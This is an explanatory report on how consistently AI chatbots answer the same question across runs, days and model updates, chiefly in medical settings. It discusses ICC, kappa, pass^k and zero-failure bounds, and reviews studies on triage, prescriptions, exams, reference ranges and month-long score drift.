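Researchers also choose between "consistency" and "absolute agreement". Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 3 in one round and 2, 3 and 4 in the next. The consistency ICC is 1, because the order and spacing have not changed. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* recommends absolute agreement for test–retest studies. This matters especially for chatbots, because a consistency ICC would not change after an update that made every answer worse by the same amount.

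### A case where the ICC measures change

In *Large Language Models for Traumatic Dental Injuries Across Web‐Based and Mobile‐Based Interfaces*, Cekic, Kumru and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 20 questions about injured teeth at 9 a.m. on five consecutive days in May 2025, through both the website and the mobile app. Dentists scored the answers to the ten open-ended questions for overall quality, from 1 to 5, and scored the reliability of the information on a second scale. The published ICCs are very low, between 0.00 and 0.44. Cekic and colleagues treated the higher ones as a sign of consistency and ranked Qwen2.5-Max on the mobile app first.

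The study also splits the variance into parts due to the day, the question and everything else (the residual). For the quality of Qwen's answers on the website, these were 0.002, 0.134 and 0.400. The usual ICC is the question's share of the total, 0.134 / 0.536 = 0.25. It is low largely because the questions scored alike, with typical scores that differed by about a third of a point. If the variance between questions had been ten times as large and the day-to-day fluctuation had stayed the same, the ICC would have been 0.77.

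But the paper reports this ICC as 0.00, which is the day variance divided by the sum of the day variance and the residual variance (0.002 / 0.402). The same calculation for Qwen's quality scores on the mobile app gives 0.243 / 0.573 = 0.42, which also matches the published figure. This formula reproduces all 16 ICCs in the paper to within rounding.

The published ICCs increase when all of a chatbot's scores rise or fall together between days, so a high value indicates change. Qwen on the mobile app, which the paper calls the most consistent, had the largest shared swings between days relative to its other variation. On the website, its ICC was 0.00 and it had almost no shared swings.

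The usual formula would give ICCs between 0.09 and 0.34, but these values are doubtful too, because the variance between questions is exactly 0.134 in all 16 rows (four chatbots, two interfaces and two scales). Separate estimates would almost never all match, so the figure may be a pooled value or a mistake. The study's data therefore cannot be used to determine which chatbot answered open-ended questions most consistently. On yes–no questions, where the results do not depend on these figures, Qwen had a kappa of 1 on both interfaces, while DeepSeek-V3 had 0.75 on the website and 0.42 on the mobile app.

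### Right every time

For someone who relies on a chatbot repeatedly, the useful figure may be how often it gets a question right on all *k* tries. Researchers write this as pass^*k*. It is easy to confuse with pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, which can be high even when a system is right only occasionally.

If a chatbot answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, it is right on all *k* tries with probability *p*ᵏ. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets this out for software agents. At 95% per try, the chance of being right on all ten tries is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

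Chatbots with the same average accuracy of 95% can differ in how many questions they answer correctly in all ten of ten runs. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of being right on every question, it will answer about 60% of the questions correctly in all ten runs. If it is always right on 95 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other five, it will answer 95% of them correctly in all ten. Only repeated runs of each question can distinguish these two chatbots.

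A simple estimate of pass^*k* from *n* runs, *c* of them correct, is (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, which is too high on average. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives a formula without this bias: the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all of them. With eight correct runs out of ten and *k* = 2, this is 28 / 45, or 62%, while the simple estimate is 64%.

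The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. In *Bank-World* (2026), agents built on three models attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one setting, Grok succeeded at least once on 80% of tasks, Gemini on 76% and Opus on 68%. But Opus succeeded all eight times on 24% of tasks, Grok on 4% and Gemini on none. The gap between Opus and Gemini was much narrower when only two tries both had to succeed, at 33% against 24%. Opus either always or never solved many of the tasks, whereas Gemini solved most of them on some tries but not others.

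### When nothing goes wrong

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the upper limit for small drug trials in which no patient is harmed. If the true failure rate is π, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for π gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

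π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a chatbot completes 60 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 4.9%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut from drug safety, the "rule of 3", which approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, giving 5% for 60 runs. A tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. Five correct answers in a row to one question are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

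The runs also have to be independent and come from the conditions the estimate is meant to cover. Sixty runs of one question can put an upper limit on the failure rate for that question only. Ten runs each of six questions are weaker evidence about patients' questions in general than one run each of 60 different questions, because failures tend to cluster on particular questions. Runs from a single afternoon, however many there are, can't put an upper limit on the failure rate after next month's update.

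### The grader's inconsistency

Most of these studies compare grades, not the answers themselves. If a grader is inconsistent, two identical answers can receive different grades, and the difference will look like inconsistency in the chatbot.

Human graders are often inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of evidence for this. In one experiment it covers, from computing education, 28 graders used the same rubric but hardly agreed with each other, and they were inconsistent even when they regraded their own work. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the ICC for a single grader was 0.52 for the overall quality of chatbots' answers, 0.25 for patient safety and 0.15 for relevance. At 0.15, only about a seventh of the variance in one grader's scores comes from differences between the answers.

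In the anatomy study, one pair of experts appears to have graded the first round and a different pair the second. Before settling their differences, the two experts in a pair gave the same accuracy rating 82% to 90% of the time, so some of the apparent change between rounds may have come from the graders. Izadi and colleagues did not measure agreement between their surgeons.

Researchers can measure how much of the variance in scores comes from the graders by including exact copies of some answers without telling them. If scores for the chatbot's repeated answers to the same question have a variance of 0.40, and scores for exact copies of one answer have a variance of 0.30, then only about 0.10 comes from the chatbot.

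Grades can also hide real changes. Izadi and colleagues note that clinics' advice on when patients may exercise after weight-loss surgery ranges from seven days to six months or more. Two answers that gave different waiting times could both earn full marks, and the patient would not know which to follow. Graders can avoid both problems by judging directly whether the two answers recommend the same action, as Xiao and colleagues' reviewers did.

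### Why two rounds are too few

Asking every question twice gives a fair estimate of average agreement if there are many questions, but it is a poor way to measure the consistency of any one of them. If a question gets "hospital" 90% of the time and "home" 10% of the time, two answers will usually match. All the answers would match only 35% of the time with ten runs and 12% of the time with twenty.

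Two rounds also cannot show how instability is distributed across questions. If a chatbot gives its usual answer to every question 95% of the time, two rounds agree on 90.5% of questions. They agree just as often for a second chatbot that never changes its answer on 81% of questions and chooses between two answers at random on the other 19%. The second chatbot would be easier to make safe, because a hospital could find the unstable questions and send them to a nurse. Ten runs would distinguish the two, because the first chatbot gives ten identical answers to about 60% of questions and the second to 81%.

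For a fixed number of queries, repeating each question more often means testing fewer questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that repeating questions reduces the uncertainty from run-to-run variation but not the uncertainty from having tested only some of the possible questions. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time on average, and its success rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. By their formula, asking 20 questions ten times each gives a standard error of 7.0 points for its average accuracy. Asking 200 questions once each takes the same number of queries and gives a standard error of 2.8 points, but cannot measure repeatability. A study of both accuracy and repeatability needs many questions and several repeats of each, or at least of those where a changed answer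 would be dangerous.

### What a study should report

Anyone who wants to interpret or repeat a reliability study needs to know which product it tested, the exact model version if the provider discloses it, the test dates, the interface, and settings such as temperature, memory and web search. Stadler and colleagues report these details well, giving full version names, the months of testing, the temperature and the prompts. They also published their code and state that the five runs followed one another within about one to two hours, so their figures mostly reflect run-to-run variation. Izadi and colleagues give the dates or versions of their chatbots but not the interval between the two rounds, so a reader cannot tell whether the chatbots had minutes or weeks to change.

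Studies should report the number of repeats per question beside every agreement figure. For an ICC, they should also give its type and the variances used to calculate it. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* sets a good example for graders' agreement by giving the formulas and both the single-measure and average-measure ICCs. For kappa, studies should state how many answers fell into each category and how often the rounds agreed on the urgent ones.

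Studies should report agreement on the recommendation first, and text similarity separately. The most useful thing a study can publish is the full set of answers, with the recommendation extracted from each. Other researchers can then calculate whichever measure they need and find mistakes like the one in the dental study.

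## How often chatbots change their answers to the same question

Xiao and colleagues asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about breathing and lung disease twice in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent advice on 94.0% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%. Other studies of repeated questions report agreement from below 1% to almost 99%. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers asked and how they compared the answers, though the choice of model matters too.

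### Breathing problems, asked twice

The research team took 100 of the 150 questions from patients' public enquiries and wrote the other 50. A third of the questions described emergencies that needed an ambulance or an emergency department at once, a third described problems that needed a medical assessment within three days, and the rest described problems that needed a routine appointment or care at home. The first round ran from 1 to 5 July and the second from 11 to 15 July, so about ten days separated the two answers to a typical question. Each question went into a new conversation on the chatbot's public website, after a sentence asking for a clear and concise answer to a patient.

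An investigator who took no part in the grading removed the chatbots' names, the times and the round numbers from all 900 answers. Two respiratory physicians graded each answer against a standard that a panel had written for that question in advance, and a senior colleague settled their most important disagreements. Reviewers then compared the two answers to each question side by side, without knowing which chatbot had produced them or which answer came first.

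| Pairs of answers, out of 150 | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinically consistent | 141 (94.0%) | 134 (89.3%) | 127 (84.7%) |
| Clinically meaningfully different | 8 (5.3%) | 13 (8.7%) | 18 (12.0%) |
| Contradictory | 1 (0.7%) | 3 (2.0%) | 5 (3.3%) |
| Major triage inconsistency | 2 (1.3%) | 5 (3.3%) | 8 (5.3%) |

*The last row overlaps with the two above it.*

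ChatGPT's triage advice had a major inconsistency, such as "go to hospital" in one round and "wait at home" in the other, on about 1.3% of questions (95% confidence interval about 0.4% to 4.7%). Grok's did on about 5.3% (about 2.7% to 10.2%). These rates are imprecise because they rest on so few cases.

The chatbots repeated many of their errors. In the first round, ChatGPT gave 18 clinically unacceptable answers, meaning that they were inaccurate or unsafe, missed an essential warning sign or understated the urgency. Only nine of its 150 pairs of answers were inconsistent, so it gave much the same advice about ten days later in at least nine of those 18 cases. By the same reasoning, Gemini repeated at least 12 of its 28 unacceptable answers and Grok at least 16 of its 39.

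The share of acceptable answers barely moved between rounds. It went from 88.0% to 86.7% for ChatGPT, from 81.3% to 80.0% for Gemini and from 74.0% to 72.0% for Grok. Individual questions moved more. The kappas for acceptability across the two rounds were 0.78, 0.68 and 0.59, which implies that the verdict changed on roughly 7 questions for ChatGPT, 15 for Gemini and 24 for Grok. (The counts are approximate because no whole number of changed verdicts gives exactly the published kappas.)

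Some of the changed verdicts may be due to the physicians. Before they resolved their disagreements, their kappa for whether the same answer was acceptable was 0.86, not far above ChatGPT's 0.78 between rounds. This problem affects the side-by-side comparison less.

The 94.0% reflects both run-to-run variation and any changes to the service, because the researchers could not separate the two. It therefore shows what a patient who came back ten days later could expect from ChatGPT.

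### Prescriptions and examination questions

Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, tested five chatbots on a task that pharmacists do every day. They gave the chatbots 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition and asked for every medication problem in each. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, such as wrong doses and drug interactions. The chatbots reviewed the prescriptions twice, 24 hours apart, in April 2026, through their public websites with internet access on.

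The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two rounds ranged from 0.82 for ByteDance's Doubao to 0.95 for Moonshot AI's Kimi. ChatGPT performed poorly in much the same way on both days. It had the second-highest ICC, 0.94, but found only 45% of the problems, the lowest share of the five chatbots, compared with 70% for Kimi. The version tested was GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old model, so the result is weak evidence about newer versions. ChatGPT's exact ICC deserves some caution because its published confidence interval is more than twice as wide as would be normal for 100 prescriptions.

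These ICCs probably overstate the chatbots' consistency. The other four confidence intervals fit ICCs calculated from the number of problems found in each prescription. By that measure, if a chatbot found a dangerous interaction on the first day but missed it on the second and found a wrong dose instead, its score for that prescription would stay the same. A pharmacist who relied on the second answer would miss the interaction.

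Repeated answers to exam questions with fixed options also show high agreement. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking in the medical laboratory professional title*, tested the two chatbots on ten years of questions from a Chinese qualifying exam for laboratory staff. Each chatbot answered all four exam papers three times through its website, with web search off and at least 24 hours between sessions. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.72 and 0.84 on every paper.

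Those kappas are modest compared with the raw agreement because so few of the answers were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right in all three sessions on 90% of the questions, wrong in all three on 6%, and right in some sessions but not others on 4%. For ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking, the shares were 85%, 8% and 7%. Any two sessions therefore gave the same result, right or wrong, about 97% of the time for DeepSeek and 96% for ChatGPT. The paper gives the total as 3,879 questions, but the four examination papers add up to 3,909.

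If either chatbot ever got a question wrong, it usually did so on most or all attempts. Niu and colleagues interpret these repeated errors as stable gaps in knowledge. A student who checked a wrong answer by asking the same chatbot again would usually get the same mistake.

### Why closed questions look steadier than open advice

Changes are harder to see in answers to closed questions, which have a fixed set of options. Two random answers to a true–false question agree half the time, and two random choices among five options agree a fifth of the time. A chatbot can also change its reasoning and still choose the same option. A grader who records only "right" or "wrong" will also miss a change from one wrong option to another.

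Examination questions normally have one defensible answer, which may have been in the model's training data. Niu and colleagues could not rule this out, because the questions they used also appear in test-preparation books and online databases. The model gives a memorised answer a probability close to 1, so the answer rarely changes between runs.

Open-ended advice has many parts that can change separately. If an answer contains ten recommendations, and each has an independent 97% chance of being the same next time, all ten will be the same only about 74% of the time. A study that counts any change as a disagreement will find about 74% agreement, while one that compares only the main recommendation will find 97%.

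*Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues, 2025) tested 2024 versions of these chatbots on nine questions about pain that spreads from the lower back into the leg. The researchers asked each chatbot each question three times and used plagiarism software to measure how much text the answers shared. The median overlap ranged from 26% to 68%, which they rated "unacceptable" to "questionable".

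Two reviewers also sorted every answer by whether it said the patient should, could, or should not have the treatment or test, or was unclear. Each reviewer's ratings of the three answers agreed closely, with kappas from 0.70 to 1.0. The chatbots had mostly given the same advice in different words. The kappas are imprecise because there were only nine questions, but unlike the text scores, they suggest that the answers were consistent.

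For ChatGPT-4o, verdicts differed more between the two reviewers (kappa 0.54) than across the chatbot's three answers when judged by the same reviewer (kappas 0.79 and 0.70). The reviewers disagreed partly because the advice was vague enough for two trained readers to understand it differently. A patient might also read the same answer differently on two occasions.

The recommendations that stayed the same often conflicted with clinical guidelines. ChatGPT-4o and Claude each matched the guidelines on three of the nine questions, and Perplexity, the best, matched them on six. All six chatbots recommended exercise therapy, which the guidelines included only as an option. Their agreement would have made this advice look better supported than it was to anyone who asked several of them.

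### Numbers and lists

Chatbots can give a wide range of answers to a question that asks for a number, even when the question specifies the format. For *ChatGPT and reference intervals* (2025), Meyer, Schömig and Streichert sent 726,000 requests through the API to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. Each request asked for the normal range of one laboratory measurement in a 30-year-old man or woman of a given height and weight, and told the model to reply with only the lower limit, the upper limit and the unit. All three models are now old, so the figures are historical.

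The researchers measured the spread of each limit with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median coefficient was 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper limits. If the upper limit for some substance averaged 100, a coefficient of 15.8% would mean a standard deviation of about 16. A patient's result of 105 could then be normal according to one answer and high according to the next.

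These figures come from only 246,842 of the replies, because Meyer and colleagues left out the many measurements for which fewer than 80% of replies used the same unit in the same notation. They note that this may have hidden some of the worst instability. The replies also contained errors that a fixed format does not prevent. In one, the model multiplied the recommended blood concentration of the drug cyclosporin by the patient's weight, which turned a range of 50–200 into 3,500–14,000.

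Answers varied most for measurements on which laboratories disagree. For measurements without an agreed international standard, the coefficient for lower limits was about three times as high as for well-standardised ones. This is probably because the training text contains several ranges, each correct for some laboratory, so the model has several plausible continuations. A patient can avoid the problem by typing in the range printed on the laboratory report.

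Lists change more than any other kind of answer if researchers count any difference as a change. In January 2026 the marketing-research company SparkToro published a test of brand and product recommendations. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers ran the same 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times in total. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that two runs of the same prompt in ChatGPT or Google's AI search had less than a 1% chance of returning the same list of brands. The same list in the same order appeared less than 0.1% of the time.

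Identical lists would be rare even if a chatbot always chose from the same few brands. Suppose it knows ten suitable brands and names five at random. There are 252 possible sets of five, or 30,240 if order counts. Two runs would return the same set about 0.4% of the time, although each brand would appear in half of all answers. The SparkToro researchers likewise found that the percentage of answers in which a brand appeared was more consistent than its position in the list.

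Using 600 volunteers makes the test resemble ordinary use, but it also mixes several sources of variation. The volunteers' accounts may have differed in location, subscription or saved memories, and web searches may have returned different pages. The result shows that two shoppers are unlikely to see the same list, but not how often one shopper would see a different list if they asked again a minute later.

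### True or false, ten times

Chatbots can change their answers even to yes-or-no questions. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false and compared its answer with the article's finding. They gave the same prompt ten times to GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and to GPT-5 mini, a small model, in mid-2025.

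When asked about each hypothesis ten times, GPT-3.5 changed its answer on 19.8% of the hypotheses in 2024, and GPT-5 mini did so on 13.2% in 2025. GPT-3.5 was right all ten times on 66.3% and GPT-5 mini on 72.9%, while each model was wrong all ten times on 13.9%. The paper presents the fact that GPT-5 mini got more than a quarter of the hypotheses wrong at least once as evidence of poor consistency, but about half of these were hypotheses it consistently got wrong.

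Washington State University's *AI gets a D* quotes Cicek as saying that several cases came out "five true, five false". Such even splits were uncommon. In 2025 only 9.2% of the hypotheses received between four and nine right answers out of ten, and that range includes lopsided results such as nine to one. GPT-5 mini's instability was concentrated in a minority of the hypotheses. If it had the same 80% chance of being right on every hypothesis, it would have been right all ten times on only 11% of them.

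Much of the model's consistency came from its tendency to answer "true". When the article reported no support for a hypothesis, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 13.6% of the time and GPT-5 mini 16.4%. A manager who asked ten times whether a business idea was sound would mostly have received the same encouraging answer each time.

Chatbots can also make both stable and unstable errors on open questions. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool* tested ChatGPT-4 on 30 questions about X-rays in orthodontics, asking each one 30 times, and an expert graded all 900 answers. Half of the questions received the same grade every time. ChatGPT-4 answered seven of these correctly all 30 times and four incorrectly all 30 times. Grades for the other half varied. Overall, only 34.1% of the answers were correct.

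### Newer models and smaller models

Older comparisons between versions of ChatGPT mostly found the later version more consistent. *Accuracy and Repeatability of ChatGPT Based on a Set of Multiple-Choice Questions* tested ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 on 30 multiple-choice questions about hearing tests, asking each question 20 times. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 30% of the questions correctly every time, and ChatGPT 4 answered 50% correctly every time. In Meyer and colleagues' study, the typical spread of GPT-3.5 Turbo's upper limits was nearly four times that of GPT-4o's.

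More consistent chatbots were not always more accurate. *Evaluation of the accuracy, consistency, and scientific reliability of AI-powered Chatbots* tested two versions of ChatGPT on questions about root-canal treatment in the morning, afternoon and evening. Consistency was 94.4% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 98.9% for ChatGPT-4o. Both answered between 81% and 89% of questions correctly in each session, with no significant difference between them.

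A newer model can be less consistent than an older one. In *Comparative evaluation of the accuracy and reliability of ChatGPT versions*, a study of advice about the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, 81.5% of ChatGPT-3.5's repeated answers were "basically the same", compared with 48.1% of ChatGPT-4o's. ChatGPT-4o still scored higher for accuracy. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 231 words, so they had more content that could differ. Another 48.1% of its answers were "not exactly the same", a label that does not show whether a patient would have acted differently.

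More recently, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models choose between a 50% chance of winning 20 units of a play currency and a smaller sum for certain. They varied the certain sum from 5 to 15 and repeated each choice 50 times at temperature 1. From the answers they estimated the sum at which the model had no preference, and how much that estimate varied between repetitions. Across 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, variation mostly fell with each generation, with GPT-5.6 mini the one exception. Within each generation, the larger models varied less.

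Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the trend to newer models' greater use of a fixed rule, which is to compare the gamble's average winnings with the certain sum and choose the larger. The gamble is worth 10 units on average, so a model that applies this rule will take any certain sum above 10 every time. The same explanation would fit arithmetic and other questions with a recognised method. It gives little reason to expect equally consistent answers to questions without one, such as whether a patient's headache needs prompt medical attention.

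Current models from different companies also varied by different amounts. The standard deviation was 0.31 units for Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 therefore varied the most, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable of the four. Its variation was still small for a gamble worth 10 units. Opus 5 was also more cautious and more attentive to the setting of the choice.

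A model's size affects how consistently it answers at least as much as its release date does. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models three times on each of 226 questions about changes in land recorded by satellites over four decades. The six leading models were each right on some attempts and wrong on others for 11 to 28 questions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same generation as Claude Opus 5.5, was inconsistent in this way on 83 questions, and GPT-6 Luna on 100. A company that moves its customers to a smaller model to save money could make the answers much less repeatable, even if the smaller model is just as new.

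The table lists these results with those of the examination and hypothesis studies. More attempts give a model more chances to change its answer, so rows can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Model | Attempts | Right every time | Sometimes right | Wrong every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Niu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Niu and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking | 3 | 85% | 7% | 8% |
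| Cicek and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Cicek and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 10 | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| *EarthRecord* | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| *EarthRecord* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| *EarthRecord* | Qwen 3.7 Flash | 3 | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| *EarthRecord* | GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 19% | 44% | 37% |

*Percentages calculated from the published counts and shares, and rounded.*

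GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were right every time on almost the same number of questions. Sonnet was less consistent on the rest but more accurate overall, because it sometimes correctly answered questions that GPT-6.1 Sol always got wrong. Qwen 3.7 Flash was more consistent than GPT-6 Luna mainly because it failed more questions on every attempt. In both pairs, a buyer who chose by consistency alone would pick the less accurate model.

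### Easy questions, right every time

Even the best models occasionally fail on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such prompts. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The researchers arranged the prompts in families of four close variants and ran them repeatedly.

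The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family of variants at least once in four tries, so the test would have shown no difference between them by that more generous measure.

The drop is roughly what occasional, scattered failures would produce, since four independent tries with a 97% chance of success each would all succeed 88.5% of the time. But the failures clustered by type. Of all wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

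The 85.8% figure combines test-retest reliability with agreement across rewordings, so it is not directly comparable with Xiao and colleagues' 94.0%. It may be more useful to people who use a chatbot every day, since they rarely ask a question twice in the same words. The test deliberately used questions on which a failure would be surprising, so its results do not show how often chatbots fail on everyday questions.

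### When more is at stake

Xiao and colleagues' published tables do not show whether the chatbots were less consistent in emergencies. The paper breaks down acceptability by risk, but not consistency. Acceptability fell from 96% on low-risk questions to 78% on high-risk ones for ChatGPT, and from 88% to 58% for Grok. Any number of ChatGPT's nine inconsistent pairs could have come from the 50 emergencies, so its rate of inconsistency there could be anywhere from zero to 18%. For Grok, the range is zero to 46%.

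Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that chatbots' answers are less stable on difficult clinical work. Doubao and Qwen, which had the lowest ICCs, varied most on drug interactions and on drugs that did not match the diagnosis. Both were steady on the form of a drug and how to take it, which a chatbot can often check by matching the text against a rule. The largest fluctuations were in prescriptions for cancer, children and pain. These specialties involve both hard judgements and serious consequences, so the study cannot show which of the two causes the variation. Difficulty is the more likely cause, because *EarthRecord* found a similar pattern where no patient was at risk. The six leading models had mixed results on 13.7% of mapping questions but on only 4.6% of questions they could compute from the records.

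The direction of a change matters as well as its frequency. A chatbot that changes its advice from "see a doctor this week" to "call an ambulance" may waste an evening and an emergency crew's time, but the opposite change may lead to a death. Xiao and colleagues report how often each chatbot understated the urgency within a round, but the counts of inconsistent pairs do not separate the two directions.

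The researchers used equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions to compare the chatbots, but real patients probably ask far more routine questions. ChatGPT's overall consistency in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 94.0%, even if its advice in emergencies is less consistent than that. The study also tested only the chatbot's first reply. Patients would often answer a follow-up question or add a symptom, and two conversations that began identically could then differ more.

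The health studies that repeated questions often enough to identify unstable ones used older products, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4. The hearing study collected 20 answers to each question, and the orthodontic study collected 30. Xiao and colleagues tested much newer chatbots but collected only two answers per question, too few to identify the unstable questions.

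## How answers move over days and weeks

Two rounds of answers, as in Xiao and colleagues' study, cannot show whether a chatbot changed a little each day or all at once on a single day. To find out, researchers have to ask the same products the same questions repeatedly for weeks.

### A month of daily questions

Vasilyev gave two prompts to five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using the public chat interfaces of three companies. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, High and Max. One prompt listed 40 actions by US presidents and asked for a score from −5 to +5 for each. The other listed 15 hypothetical reforms and asked for scores from 1 to 5. The chatbots also rated their confidence in each score and gave a reason in at most 100 characters. The study produced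 16,500 judgements.

To measure movement, Vasilyev took the scores that a chatbot gave the same item on days that were *d* days apart and averaged the absolute differences between them:

*D*(*d*) = Σ |*v*(*t* + *d*, *i*) − *v*(*t*, *j*)| / (4*N*)

*v*(*t*, *j*) is the item's score on day *t* in run *j*, and *N* is the number of pairs of days that are *d* days apart, or 30 − *d*. Each day has two runs, so each pair of days gives four differences. For *d* = 0, the only comparison is between a day's first and second runs. Averaging over all the items gives one figure for each chatbot at each gap. Vasilyev stopped at 25 days because longer gaps leave fewer than five pairs of days.

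Vasilyev calls *D* the drift, but run-to-run variation would keep it above zero even for a chatbot that never changed. The same-day figure, which measures this chance variation, was between 0.27 and 0.39 points for Gemini and the Claude configurations and 0.55 for Mistral on the presidential actions. Two runs on the same day rarely gave an action scores with opposite signs, one good and the other bad. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases for the Claude configurations, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

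Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the daily reshuffling of the items, because the increase appeared for every chatbot and one more day of news could hardly have changed the long-term effects of a decision made years ago. How far an item had moved in the list made little difference, so the chatbots do not seem to simply favour items near the top or bottom.

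After that first jump, the scores moved slowly. As the gap grew from one day to 25 days, *D* rose by 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral, and by less or not at all for the reforms. For these four configurations, it reached 0.46 to 0.62 after 25 days. Waiting that long changed a judgement less than switching to another company's chatbot on the same day. After 25 days, a quarter of the actions had a *D* above 0.6 to 0.7.

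A small rise in *D* can reflect a larger shift in the average score. Suppose a chatbot scores an action +2 or +3 with equal chances at the start of the month, and gives +3 three times out of four by the end. Its average score has risen by 0.25. Two scores from different periods differ by 0.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for two scores from the first period and 0.375 for two from the second. *D* therefore rises only about 0.06 above the average same-day figure. For items like this one, the growth that Vasilyev measured would correspond to shifts of roughly 0.25 to 0.37 points.

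### Three changes behind unchanged names

*D* pools the whole month, so it does not show when the scores moved. Vasilyev also compared the days one by one and found three periods in which a product behaved differently. The table gives some of the differences. The size of a score is its distance from zero.

| Product and period | Measure | Usual, or before | Changed, or after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
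| Claude Sonnet 5, six days | Length of comments (characters) | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| | Average reform score | 3.67 | 3.41 |
| | Actions scored zero | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Mistral, from 27 September | Length of comments on actions | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| | Size of action scores | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| | Confidence about actions | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 High, five days | Size of action scores | 2.80–2.81 | 2.04 |
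| | Actions scored zero | 0.3–1.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 Max, five days | Size of action scores | 2.86–2.89 | 1.97 |
| | Actions scored zero | 0.2–2.5% | 14.3% |

Vasilyev noticed the change in Sonnet by asking the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026. On six days between 18 and 24 September it answered the end of August 2026, and on those days its comments were longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial and less contested. On 22 September it answered January 2026 again, and its comments and ratings returned to their usual levels that day. Its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed.

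A model's stated cutoff is weak evidence of its identity, but here the stated cutoff and the style of the answers changed together. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. A rewritten system prompt that mentioned a later date might also have caused both changes. An early release of Sonnet 5.5 is an unlikely explanation, because that model gave its cutoff as June 2026 when it appeared in the menu on 28 September.

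Mistral's change was much larger. On 27 September the incognito mode in Vasilyev's account became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. The company had been moving customers to a redesigned product in phases since 14 September, and its documentation did not say which model the new version used. Mistral's comments became about three times as long overnight, and its scores became milder and less confident. On five of the eight measures Vasilyev compared, the range of daily values after the switch did not overlap with the range before it.

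The new Mistral system was also more consistent. The average difference between the two daily runs fell from 0.66 to 0.46, so the figure of 0.55 for the whole month is an average across two systems and isn't accurate for either. Because Mistral moved accounts in phases, two people who asked the same question on the same day in late September may have been using different systems.

The change in Opus 5 was the hardest to notice. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, the model gave more neutral scores with less confidence at both effort settings, and words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared about twice as often in its comments. Its reported knowledge cutoff and the length of its comments did not change. Its normal behaviour returned on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July, and Vasilyev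 does not know the cause.

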